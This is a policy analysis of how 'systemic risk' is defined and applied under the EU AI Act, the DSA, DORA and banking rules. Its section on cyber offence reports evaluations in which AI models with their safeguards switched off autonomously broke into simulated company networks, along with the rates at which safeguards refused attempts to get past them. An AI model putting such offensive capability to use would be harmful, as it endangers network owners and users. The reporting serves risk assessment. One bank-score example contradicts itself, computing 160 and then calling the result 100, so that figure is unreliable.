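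The second mistake is to change the meaning of "no systemic risk" from a statement about a legal category to a reassurance that the model is safe. If most of the banks in one country are the supplier's customers, the model may fall outside the legal category and still be the most likely cause of that country's next banking crisis. Hacker and colleagues list the ordinary reasons for a threshold: it spares small firms, gives everyone a clear line and concentrates enforcement where it is most useful. None of these reasons implies that models below the threshold are safe.

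Uuk and colleagues, for example, invited this inference when they told their survey participants that, under the Act, models "are considered to have systemic risks when" training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Exceeding that threshold is only one way for a model to enter the category, but the sentence presents it as the whole test. The wording had little effect on the survey, which concerned only the largest models, but a participant who remembered it would have misunderstood the law.

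### From measurable banks to measurable models

A third hypothetical argument changes the meaning of "systemic risk" in its second premise. The first premise is that bank supervisors can measure systemic risk, at least in part, and the second is that the AI Office regulates systemic risk. The conclusion is that the AI Office could measure a model's systemic risk if it tried hard enough. But supervisors measure a property of the links between institutions, while the AI Office deals with what a single model enables people to do.

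The difference shows up in the numbers. In the earlier example of three banks, B has lent 12 to A and has capital of 5. If A fails and lenders lose between 5% and 40% of what A owed them, the two loss rates in Furfine's simulation, B's loss lies between

0.05 × 12 = 0.6 and 0.40 × 12 = 4.8

The higher figure is eight times the lower, but B survives in both cases, so the supervisor has an answer.

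For the pathogen, a comparable estimate would multiply the number of people who try to make one by the chance that each succeeds with the model's help. Suppose that experts put the number of people between 10 and 1,000, and the chance of success between one in 10,000 and one in 100. The expected number of successful attacks then lies between

10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

The higher figure is ten thousand times the lower. These ranges are invented, but nobody has records of would-be attackers that could narrow them. Tests can usefully show that one model is more helpful than another, but the size of the risk can remain almost unknown.

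The argument holds where the AI risk is systemic in the financial sense. For example, a supervisor could count the lenders that use the same credit model and add up their loans. Whether a risk can be measured depends on its mechanism, which the label "systemic" doesn't identify.

### From many risks to one conclusion

The fourth faulty inference has real examples. Its first premise is a finding about different risks that share a name, but its conclusion is about "systemic risk" as if it were a single risk.

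The survey by Uuk and colleagues is a good example of this because its method is clear and its findings are useful. They asked experts how well 27 measures would reduce systemic risks from the largest models. They compiled the measures from published proposals and refined an earlier list of 37 with help from 15 conference participants. They invited 303 people, and 76 completed the survey. Of these, about 40% worked in universities, another 40% in non-profit organisations and 8% in industry.

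The participants read nearly the full text of the AI Act's definition. They then rated each measure against four risks drawn from the Act: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias and discrimination. They had to assume that each measure was legally required, well executed and supervised by a competent regulator.

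Three measures did best. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of the experts agreed that sharing reports of safety incidents and security threats would be effective, 70% to 86% said the same of risk assessments before release, and 62% to 87% of outside audits before release. These results could easily be read as expert agreement on how to reduce systemic risk from AI.

That summary is wrong in several ways. The paper opens with labour markets and the environment among its examples of systemic risk, but neither was one of the four risks in the survey. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not invite labour market specialists. An audit before release may be an excellent way to find a dangerous capability, but the survey gives no evidence that it would help a graduate find a first job.

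The four risks also call for different treatment. Several experts wrote in comments that assessments before release work better for weapons and infrastructure than for diffuse effects on democracy. They thought emergency drills were useful against sudden threats but less so against slow ones such as bias. Some hoped to make models "unlearn" specific dangerous facts, but many doubted that this could work for prejudice, which is not a fact that engineers can remove. All 76 experts rated the measures against all four risks, so most of the ratings for each risk came from people whose main field was something else. Only 12, for example, specialised in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

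The term changes meaning within the study. According to the summary of expert comments, some experts thought that audits alone might not be enough for "complex, long-term, or systemic risks". But the survey defined all of its risks as systemic, so the word here reverts to an earlier sense, in which it means slow and diffuse. It is hard to tell whose wording this is, because the summary condenses about 120 pages of comments and was produced with some help from an AI model.

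Taxonomies can produce the same result. The taxonomy that Uuk wrote with another team concludes that systemic risks are usually cumulative. A policymaker who relied on that conclusion might plan for slow harms and be unprepared for sudden ones. Reporting the findings for each risk separately, and pooling them only where the mechanism is the same, would prevent this.

### How much harm the ambiguity does

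A reasonable reply is that these different meanings will mislead few people who matter. Technical terms often have different meanings in different documents. "Consideration" means one thing in contract law and another in conversation, and lawyers cope with the difference. The AI Act defines systemic risk and the Report explains its own usage in a footnote, so on this view anyone with a duty to perform will look up the definition that applies.

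Some evidence supports the reply. *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act* (Marsh, 2024) describes an exercise by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of algorithms. Marsh collected more than 30 real cases that might show systemic risks on platforms, chose seven that were hard to classify, and asked outside experts to argue for and against each. Only five experts, mostly from campaign groups, sent full written answers, so the exercise is more an illustration than a study. They managed without a definition and used a helpful variety of methods. They also found it easier to agree that a platform had neglected an obvious safeguard than that the risk was "systemic enough". If people can agree on what a company should have done, whether the risk is called systemic may matter less than it seems.

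But the same experts often reached very different conclusions about whether a case was systemic. Some thought a researcher had to show real effects outside the platform. Others thought this was too much to ask, because a risk is by definition something that may not happen. They also weighed freedom of speech differently against other interests. Marsh considers this variety healthy among researchers, who do not make enforcement decisions, but it is less healthy among officials. National authorities decide whether a researcher's data request concerns a systemic risk, while the Commission decides whether a platform has dealt with one, and the two could come to use the term differently.

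The underlying difficulty is one that Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario found in the DSA and call the "convergence problem", as Hacker and colleagues report. Competent experts from different disciplines can reach incompatible results, and more data would not necessarily help. In one of Marsh's examples, a deepfake of a politician may be a threat to an election, an insult to human dignity, a form of gender-based violence or an exercise of free expression. An electoral researcher could measure its effect on votes, find none and end the inquiry, while a human rights lawyer could conclude from the same evidence that the harm was complete when the video appeared.

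This problem is vagueness, meaning that people who use the same definition cannot tell what falls under it. The reply does not address it, because defining the term in each document deals with the ambiguity in the four faulty arguments, where one term has several meanings. The DSA does not define "systemic risk". *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA* (Beyer, Saab and colleagues, 2026) says this was deliberate, so that regulators, platforms and researchers could work out the category together over time.

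The legal scholar Andrea Palumbo objects to the vagueness of the systemic risk rules in the DSA and the AI Act. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) treats these rules as a single approach to regulation. As Hacker and colleagues summarize it, the constitutional concern is how much political discretion such vague rules grant, and to whom. Financial supervisors have comparatively explicit mandates and sets of indicators. The DSA and the AI Act provide neither, so their approach has a weaker democratic basis.

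The legal argument starts from the EU treaties, which reserve political choices for the legislature. In *Meroni* (1958), which concerned powers that a European authority had passed to private bodies, the Court of Justice distinguished carrying out clearly defined tasks from exercising wide discretion. The Court treats a choice as political if it involves weighing conflicting interests and judges have no objective criteria for reviewing it. In a later case about border guards at sea, the Court held that only the legislature could make rules permitting serious interference with fundamental rights.

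Suppose a platform's staff decide that a lawful but misleading post about vaccines endangers public health, and they show it to fewer people. They have restricted someone's speech, though no legislator has decided that posts of this kind should be restricted. Terms such as "civic discourse" and "society as a whole" give a judge little to check the decision against.

Defenders can answer that the legislature did decide, because it imposed the duty, listed the interests and required measures to be reasonable and proportionate. That is a serious answer, but proportionality depends on how grave the risk is, and the company is the first to judge that. The Court has not yet applied these principles to laws based on risk management, so the objection is plausible but not settled law. It is also stronger against the DSA, which directly affects what people can publish, than against the AI Act, though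 a model that refused lawful questions about viruses would raise a milder version of the same problem.

A tighter definition would reduce this discretion, but Marsh warns that strict measures could draw attention to what is easy to count, such as the share of false posts a platform detects, and away from harder questions, such as whether the posts changed any votes. In *A Dual Track Approach to Systemic Risks*, Marsh and Loi would keep the flexibility to study unfamiliar risks but standardise enough of the process for regulators to treat companies equally and compare them. That seems the right direction. Even one of the people who identified the convergence problem does not think the solution is to force everyone to agree.

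On balance, vagueness does more harm than ambiguity because it affects what companies must do and which restrictions people have to accept. Ambiguity mostly misleads people who read about the laws in surveys, summaries and speeches, and writers can prevent this by saying in a few words which sense they mean.

A definition in each document is not enough in one place, however: Recital 118 of the AI Act, which excuses platforms from certain duties if the DSA already covers the risks. An official applying it has to check risks in the AI Act sense against a list of risks in the DSA sense. *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* notes that the two kinds of risk appear to differ and might come to overlap in practice, though no law requires them to.

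## Are systemic risks confined to the most capable models?

The AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, while the other senses of the term have no such limit or a much looser one. Whether the limit makes sense is partly a question of fact, because researchers can test models of different strengths and compare the dangers. People who defend the limit may be making any of three claims:

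- **Exclusive claim:** only the most capable models pose the risk.
- **Comparative claim:** weaker models pose it too, but the most capable ones pose much more of it each time someone uses them.
- **Reach claim:** the most capable models are no more dangerous in each use, but more people use them.

The comparative claim is enough for the AI Act under the reading of "specific" that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, but the reach claim isn't, because a risk that grows only with the number of users does not come from a model's capabilities. The evidence for each claim depends heavily on the type of risk.

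### Cyber offence

The best evidence for limiting systemic risk to the most capable models comes from hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429.

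AISI switched off the cyber safeguards of all three models, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so safeguards can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failure. But nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company with the same defences might be harder to break into.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a wider range of tasks. In the FrontierCyber tests, models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In CyScenarioBench, they try to carry out an attack from start to finish.

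| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Zero Energy seems to support the exclusive claim, and Irregular's results support the comparative one, since the older model also found some flaws in real systems. The contrast may come partly from the length of the attack. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 72% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish only 3%:

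0.99^32 ≈ 0.72 and 0.90^32 ≈ 0.03

A moderate difference in skill can therefore look like the difference between a dangerous model and a harmless one.

The result also depends on the target. AISI's earlier test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack, about 20 hours' work for a human, on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A model that could not get into Zero Energy may still be able to break into a weak network, and many small firms have one. The exclusive claim therefore holds, at most, for a particular kind of target at a particular time.

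Safeguards complicate the comparison further. On its own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attackers sent each model 1,000 such requests, Astra would let 85 through and GPT-5.6 Sol would let 410 through. If all of these were hard tasks and the models succeeded at Irregular's rates, Astra would complete about 33 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 70:

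85 × 0.39 ≈ 33 and 410 × 0.17 ≈ 70

This is a rough illustration, because the figures come from different tests and a determined attacker would keep trying. But it shows that the more capable model is not always more dangerous in public use. Against a target like Zero Energy, the order would reverse, because GPT-5.6 Sol would complete no attacks.

### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is much more limited. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

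Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group made somewhat more partial progress and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

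The trial compares using AI with not using it, rather than strong models with weak ones, so it does not directly test any of the three claims. It does suggest that even the best models in mid-2025 gave novices at most modest help with laboratory work. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is no longer a good guide to today's best models.

For newer models, the public evidence is mostly developers' own assessments. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

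Anthropic's thresholds are based on the assumption that danger rises with capability, which is reasonable but isn't a measurement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about the actual extent of the risk. The claim that more capable models are more dangerous is therefore plausible for biology, but there is little direct evidence for it.

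### Persuasion

Persuasion is the clearest case against the exclusive claim. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) finds that larger models are more persuasive, as the comparative claim predicts, but also that extra training for persuasion can make small models much more persuasive. One of these is Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The UN panel concludes that developers can tune small open models to be as persuasive as leading ones, which puts large-scale influence within reach of "virtually anyone".

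The panel cites increases in persuasiveness of up to 51% from this kind of training and a further 27% from better prompts. If a leading model moves people's opinions by 10 points on average and a small one by 7, a 51% increase would bring the small model to 10.6 points, slightly above a leading model that has not had this training.

The small model would be nowhere near the AI Act's compute threshold. If training used 15 trillion tokens, the usual rule of thumb gives

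6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

or about 7% of the threshold.

The leading models in that study included GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which newer models have long since overtaken. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and finds that AI beat even world championship debaters. In its final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. This paper compares AI with people, so it gives no direct evidence about small models.

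AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speeds and message lengths, coached experts did as well as it did. Small models also write quickly, so they probably share part of the advantage, although they know less and may get more facts wrong. Those errors might not make them much less persuasive, since the UN panel reports that false claims persuaded people as effectively as true ones.

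### Hallucination and bias

The most capable models usually hallucinate less. Hacker and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 had a hallucination rate of 40% and GPT-4 had one of 29% when researchers asked them for references for systematic reviews. OpenAI released those models in 2022 and 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about today's models, but other research that Hacker and colleagues cite also finds that hallucination falls with model size and with each generation. Two specialised legal research tools had rates of 17% and 33%. That gap between tools for the same profession suggests that product design can matter about as much as the generation of the model.

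Hacker and colleagues suggest one way to rescue the comparative claim. A more advanced model may put a falsehood more convincingly, with sources that look right, so that more people act on it. Suppose readers catch 80% of the older model's errors and 50% of the newer one's. At the rates above, people would believe 8 false answers in every 100 from the older model and 14.5 from the newer one:

40 × 0.20 = 8 and 29 × 0.50 = 14.5

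The more accurate model would then mislead more people. The error rates are real, but the shares of errors that readers catch are invented. Hacker and colleagues offer the idea as a possible argument rather than a measured result.

The findings on bias are mixed. Training with human or AI feedback can reduce explicit prejudice in larger models. Implicit bias, such as associating certain jobs with men, seems to have increased with size in the Llama and GPT families. A 2025 paper by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, which Hacker and colleagues also cite, found that explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations. Another large study found that bias varied with the model and the context, and that larger models were not reliably fairer.

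Hacker and colleagues conclude from this evidence that discrimination is "specifically linked to the most advanced AI systems", partly because more people use and trust them. This is mostly the claim about reach, and it is a good reason to worry about discrimination. But it does not fit their own reading of the Act, under which the capabilities themselves must create a higher level of risk.

The most capable models may not have the most users either. Companies have good reason to run routine tasks on cheaper models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models. Some serious harms already come from weaker AI. Hacker and colleagues point to image models far from the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures, and to old AI systems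 in banks that keep failing because of poor maintenance.

### The moving target and the falling price

The AISI tests illustrate what Hacker and colleagues call the moving target problem, in which a model stops counting as one of the most advanced without becoming any safer. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could do something no other model had done. By December two other models had broken into a much better defended network. Mythos Preview can presumably still do what it did in April, and many networks are still poorly defended, but its provider could now argue that Mythos Preview no longer matches the most advanced models.

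The Act's fixed compute threshold makes a model less likely to lose its systemic-risk classification when a better one appears, because the older model is still above 10^25 FLOP. But a provider can contest the presumption by arguing about its model's capabilities, and that argument gets easier as rival models improve. The DSA largely avoids the problem, since an old platform remains covered for as long as it has enough users.

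Falling prices also make it harder to confine the risk to the most capable models. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another model reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

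The price falls fastest when a capability is new. At first it drops by 66% per quarter, and two years later by 32%. If the cost of breaking into a network like Zero Energy followed the early rate, the median of $168 would fall to about $19 in six months:

168 × 0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 19

The estimate rests on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real costs. None of the five measures hacking, so applying the rate to hacking is a guess. For an attacker who can already afford $168, access to a model without working safeguards matters more than price. The UN panel says that developers of open models have almost no ability to prevent misuse after release.

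As prices fall, a danger can spread to so many cheaper models that it stops being "specific" to the leading ones. A regulator who looked only at the risk added by the best models would then think the risk was shrinking, even though more people could carry out an attack.

### Whether early regulation buys time

Defenders of the AI Act's focus can accept all this and still argue that new dangers tend to appear first in the strongest models. Rules for those models would then give everyone else time to prepare, even if the danger later spreads. These defenders need only claim that systemic risks are confined to the most capable models for a while.

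The record on hacking supports focusing on the most capable models. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software flaws, the leading models of 2026 scored 83.1%, up from 66.6% for the previous generation and 22.6% a year earlier, according to the UN panel. The Decoder reports that AISI also sees hacking skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy. A regulator that watches the models with the best general abilities is therefore likely to be watching those with the strongest hacking skills, even if their developers never set out to build a hacking tool.

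The time has also helped defenders. In spring 2026, developers released their most capable cyber models only to selected partners, who used them to find and repair flaws in widely used software. The UN panel reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. One model found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. If those models had been open to everyone, attackers could have found many of the same flaws just as early.

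But the time is short and may be getting shorter. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that newer models have exceeded that trend. If cheap models follow a year behind the leaders, a company that takes 18 months to replace old software will finish too late.

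The argument also applies only to dangers that require a new capability. Holding back the strongest models gives no extra time to prepare for biased hiring tools, which older models can already power, or for persuasion by small models that people have downloaded and tuned. If the purpose is to gain time, someone also has to check whether the defences are ready before a model loses its systemic-risk status, but the Act's definition does not require this check.

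On balance, the AI Act's focus is well founded for cyber offence, plausible for biological weapons and weak for persuasion, hallucination and discrimination.

### Measurements that would settle the matter

The total harm from a model is roughly

H = N × h

where N is the number of times people use it for a certain purpose and h is the average harm per use. For a top model T and a small model S, therefore,

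H(T) / H(S) = N(T) / N(S) × h(T) / h(S)

If the exclusive claim is right, h(S) is close to zero. If the comparative claim is right, h(T) is much larger than h(S). If only the reach claim is right, h(S) and h(T) are similar, but N(T) is much larger than N(S). For example, a model that hallucinates at a rate of 29% instead of 40% but is used five times as often produces about 3.6 times as many errors, entirely because it is used more.

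Researchers would need to give the same tasks to a small open model, a leading model from a year earlier and the best current models. They should test each model as released and again without safeguards. They should also fine-tune the small model for the task, because an attacker would. They also need a comparison group of people working without AI, because a model that helps no more than a search engine poses no extra risk, however well it scores.

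For biology, such a trial would have to be much larger than the one by Hong and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6% to 12%, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, a trial needs about 350 people in each group:

7.84 × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.06² ≈ 353

Hong and colleagues had groups of 76 and 77, so their trial could easily have missed a doubling. Four groups of 350 would mean 1,400 people in laboratories for eight weeks, which would be expensive but not out of proportion to the danger. Because models change quickly, the researchers would also have to test all the models at the same time rather than compare results from different years.

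Providers can already count how often people use each of their models and estimate what for. Nobody has equivalent figures for open models that people run on their own computers. Investigators would have to start from known attacks and frauds and record which model, if any, the perpetrators used.

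## How each meaning decides who is regulated and what is missed

A definition of systemic risk has legal effect only once a law specifies who must act on it. The AI Act identifies these companies mainly by training compute, the DSA by number of users, and bank supervisors by a firm's place in the financial network. These methods can select entirely different companies.

### Compute, users and place in a network

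The AI Act and the DSA each rely on a single threshold, 10^25 FLOP for the AI Act and 45 million monthly users for the DSA. The DSA's threshold is about 10% of the EU's population, and the Commission adjusts it if the population changes enough. The AI Act's threshold is supposed to follow the state of the art, which changes much faster than the population does.

Banks get a score instead. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, compares the world's largest banks in five categories:

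- size
- interconnectedness, or how much the bank owes other financial firms and they owe it
- substitutability, or how hard it would be to replace services such as payments
- complexity
- cross-border activity

In each of the five categories, supervisors calculate a bank's share of the total across all the banks compared, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). The bank's score is the average of its five shares. A bank that scores 130 or more counts as globally systemically important and must hold extra capital. Supervisors can add a bank with a lower score if they judge that its failure would do comparable damage.

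Suppose a bank has 1% of the total for size, 1% for interconnectedness, 4% for substitutability, and 0.5% each for complexity and cross-border activity. Its score is

(100 + 100 + 400 + 50 + 50) / 5 = 140

The bank is designated mostly because other firms would struggle to replace its services. On size alone it would look unremarkable.

Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires (2024), in *The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, argue that large AI suppliers can become systemically important in the same way, because many financial firms depend on them and have no ready substitute. They note that authorities have reserved the label almost entirely for banks, insurers and market infrastructure such as clearing houses. American regulators can designate other financial companies too, but such decisions rest on judgement and are easier to challenge in court than a threshold. In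 2016 a federal judge struck down the designation of the insurer MetLife.

### Three invented models

Suppose three companies each offer one general-purpose model in the EU. The first is a laboratory model with a few thousand users, most of them researchers. The second is a chatbot model with 60 million users a month. The third is a payments model, and seven of the ten companies that process a region's card payments use it to decide which transactions to let through.

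| | Laboratory model | Chatbot model | Payments model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Above the AI Act's compute threshold? | Yes | No | No |
| Above the DSA's user threshold? | No | Yes | No |
| Above 130 on a bank-style score? | No | No | Yes |

The DSA applies to services rather than models, so the chatbot model's provider has the extra duties only if the chatbot is part of an online platform or search engine. If the chatbot never searches the web and shares nothing between users, the provider might not have these duties, even with 60 million users.

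The last row needs some assumptions, because nobody scores AI suppliers this way. Suppose a supervisor compared all technology suppliers to the financial sector, and the seven processors handled 70% of payments. The supplier of the payments model would then have 7,000 basis points for substitutability. But the Basel Committee caps that category at 500, so that it doesn't dominate the score. If the supplier had 50 points for size, 200 for interconnectedness, 20 for complexity and 30 for cross-border activity, its score would be

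(50 + 200 + 500 + 20 + 30) / 5 = 160

It would score only 100, below the threshold, because it has nothing in the other four categories. So even a method designed to find critical links could miss a small company with one very important product, unless supervisors used their judgement. The other two suppliers would score close to zero if hardly any financial firms relied on them.

Substitutability matters here because the remaining processors could not take over all the payments. Suppose each of the ten normally handles 10% of payments and could handle 15% in an emergency. If the model failed and stopped seven of them, the other three could process only 45% of payments, and the other 55% would fail.

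Hacker and colleagues warn that a compute threshold may overlook smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure and misclassify models that use a lot of compute but have little role in society. The payments model is exactly the kind of system such a threshold would overlook. The concern about misclassification is less convincing, because a laboratory model with a few thousand users could still help one of them make a pathogen. Compute is a reasonable indicator of that danger, but a poor one of the risk of a payments failure.

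### How far Annex XIII reaches

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. It would have a fairly good case for designating the chatbot model, because the number of registered end-users is one of the criteria, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* page gives "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The model is also only 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP short of the presumption at 10^25, and Recital 111 counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune a model before release.

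The provider could reply in two ways. First, Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in its first route, but that route mentions only capabilities, so it is unclear what the impact must be equivalent to. Second, if Hacker and colleagues are right that a designated model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, having many users is not enough. The Commission would have to identify a risk that this model poses and that is specific to high-impact capabilities. It could probably do so, since the model has 60 million users and capabilities near the frontier.

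The payments model is much harder to designate as posing systemic risk. Under Annex XIII, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once 10,000 registered business users have access to it, and this one has seven. The Commission could still try to prove a high impact by pointing to the merchants and shoppers behind those seven customers, but none of those merchants or shoppers has registered to use the model. No criterion covers whether customers could switch to another supplier or what would stop working if they couldn't.

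The European Commission may treat autonomy as decisive when classifying a model as posing systemic risk, and a model that blocks payments without human approval has some autonomy. But a model doesn't need the capabilities of a leading model to do this, so the obstacle is again Article 3(65), which limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

The AI Act's scientific panel alerts the AI Office to possible systemic risks and advises on classification, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the amended text. Panel members must have expertise in AI and be independent of AI providers. The Act does not require any of them to know how payment systems work, so the panel may lack the people best placed to notice the danger.

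Designation would not help much anyway, because the duties in Article 55, though useful, would not give the seven processors a second supplier.

### What no single designation can catch

Rules based on compute, user numbers or network scores assign duties to a single company or product, so they miss risks that only a group creates. Suppose ten companies each sell a model that was trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, has six million users and holds a tenth of the market for screening loan applications. None of the models reaches the compute or user threshold, and every bank could easily change supplier. But if the ten models learned from similar data and make the same mistakes, lenders are almost as exposed as if they shared one model. A supervisor could detect this exposure only by testing the models against each other.

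Specialised models, such as one that only scores loan applications, are a second gap, because the Act's rules on general-purpose models do not cover them. Open models are a third gap, because people can download them and run them on their own computers. The developer then can't count registered users, and a bank that does this may have no continuing contract for the model.

Failures can also start outside the regulated sector. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs an electricity grid or telephone network. If a technical fault in that system stopped digital payments, it could quickly become a financial crisis, even if the company that built the system had never sold anything to a bank.

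### Why "high risk" does not fill the gap

The AI Act's other main label, "high-risk", applies to systems based on their use and has no compute threshold. Keller and colleagues argue that it leaves out financial systemic risk altogether. If they are right, the label may not cover the payments model. They wrote about the Commission's 2021 proposal and considered developments only up to February 2023, before the Act had rules for general-purpose models.

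Under the proposal, a system was high-risk if its intended use could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The only financial use on the list of high-risk uses was scoring people's creditworthiness, which was included because of discrimination. When the Commission updated the list, it could consider whether a system might harm many people. Keller and colleagues reply that harm to many individuals differs from losses that spread from one firm to the next or that arise when similar models expose every firm to the same shock.

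They then test two defences of the omission. One is that EU law should regulate only risks that existing rules don't cover. Financial law does have rules on algorithmic trading, but Keller and colleagues find nothing comparable for most of the other ways AI could destabilise finance. The other defence is that the law should be proportionate and concentrate on the most serious risks. They find it hard to see why a biased credit score would meet that standard and a banking crisis would not.

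They also suspect that the Act could make matters worse. It may give the impression that lawmakers have dealt with the biggest dangers of AI in finance. And if all suppliers build to the same detailed requirements, their products may become more alike, which increases common exposure. The second worry is speculative, since there are many ways to meet a requirement to test for bias.

The main argument still applies to the final Act. The Act added life and health insurance to the high-risk list, again to protect individuals. It also exempted systems that detect financial fraud from the entry on credit scoring, so that entry does not cover the payments model if it screens transactions for fraud. The list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the EU directive it relies on puts banking and financial market infrastructure in sectors separate from digital infrastructure.

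The AI Omnibus postponed even the credit-scoring rules to December 2027. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that date for high-risk rules of this kind, and Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reports that European banks were pleased with the delay.

Keller and colleagues concede that the AI Act may have been the wrong law for this risk. The EU adopted a more suitable law in 2022.

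### Rules for critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms to manage their dependence on technology and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The three EU financial supervisory authorities use these registers to designate critical suppliers, which they then oversee directly.

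The criteria resemble those behind the bank score. The authorities consider how a large failure at a supplier would affect financial services, how important its customers are, whether critical functions depend on it, and how hard it would be to replace. Dependence through a subcontractor also counts. Training compute is irrelevant, so the supplier of the payments model could qualify.

The first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral AI. Many banks reach AI models through the large cloud companies, which makes the omission less serious. But a supervisor reading the register may see a contract for cloud services without learning which model a bank runs on them.

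DORA may miss some of the cases considered here. One of its measures of a supplier's importance is the assets of its customers. Payment processors move far more money than they hold, so this measure can understate the importance of their suppliers. DORA also exempts suppliers that provide services in only one member state, to financial firms active only in that state. If most lenders in a small country used the same local credit model, its supplier could be exempt even though the supplier's failure might stop lending in the whole country.

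The authorities' powers are limited as well. They can inspect a critical supplier and fine it for refusing to cooperate, but they can only recommend changes, which the supplier may reject if it gives reasons. As a last resort, national supervisors can tell financial firms to stop using the supplier. With seven of ten processors using the same model, that order could cause the outage it was meant to prevent.

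The UK's critical third parties regime, also in force since January 2025, is tougher in law, but the government has been slow to use it. The Treasury can designate a supplier, with no fixed threshold, if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Once a supplier is designated, financial regulators can make rules that bind it directly. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the government for not yet designating any suppliers.

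Both regimes deal mainly with services that stop working or are attacked. They suit a crash of the payments model well, but not a credit model that runs without interruption while underestimating flood risk, because nothing is disrupted until the loans go bad. Bank supervisors can make each bank check its own models, but that still means examining lenders one at a time.

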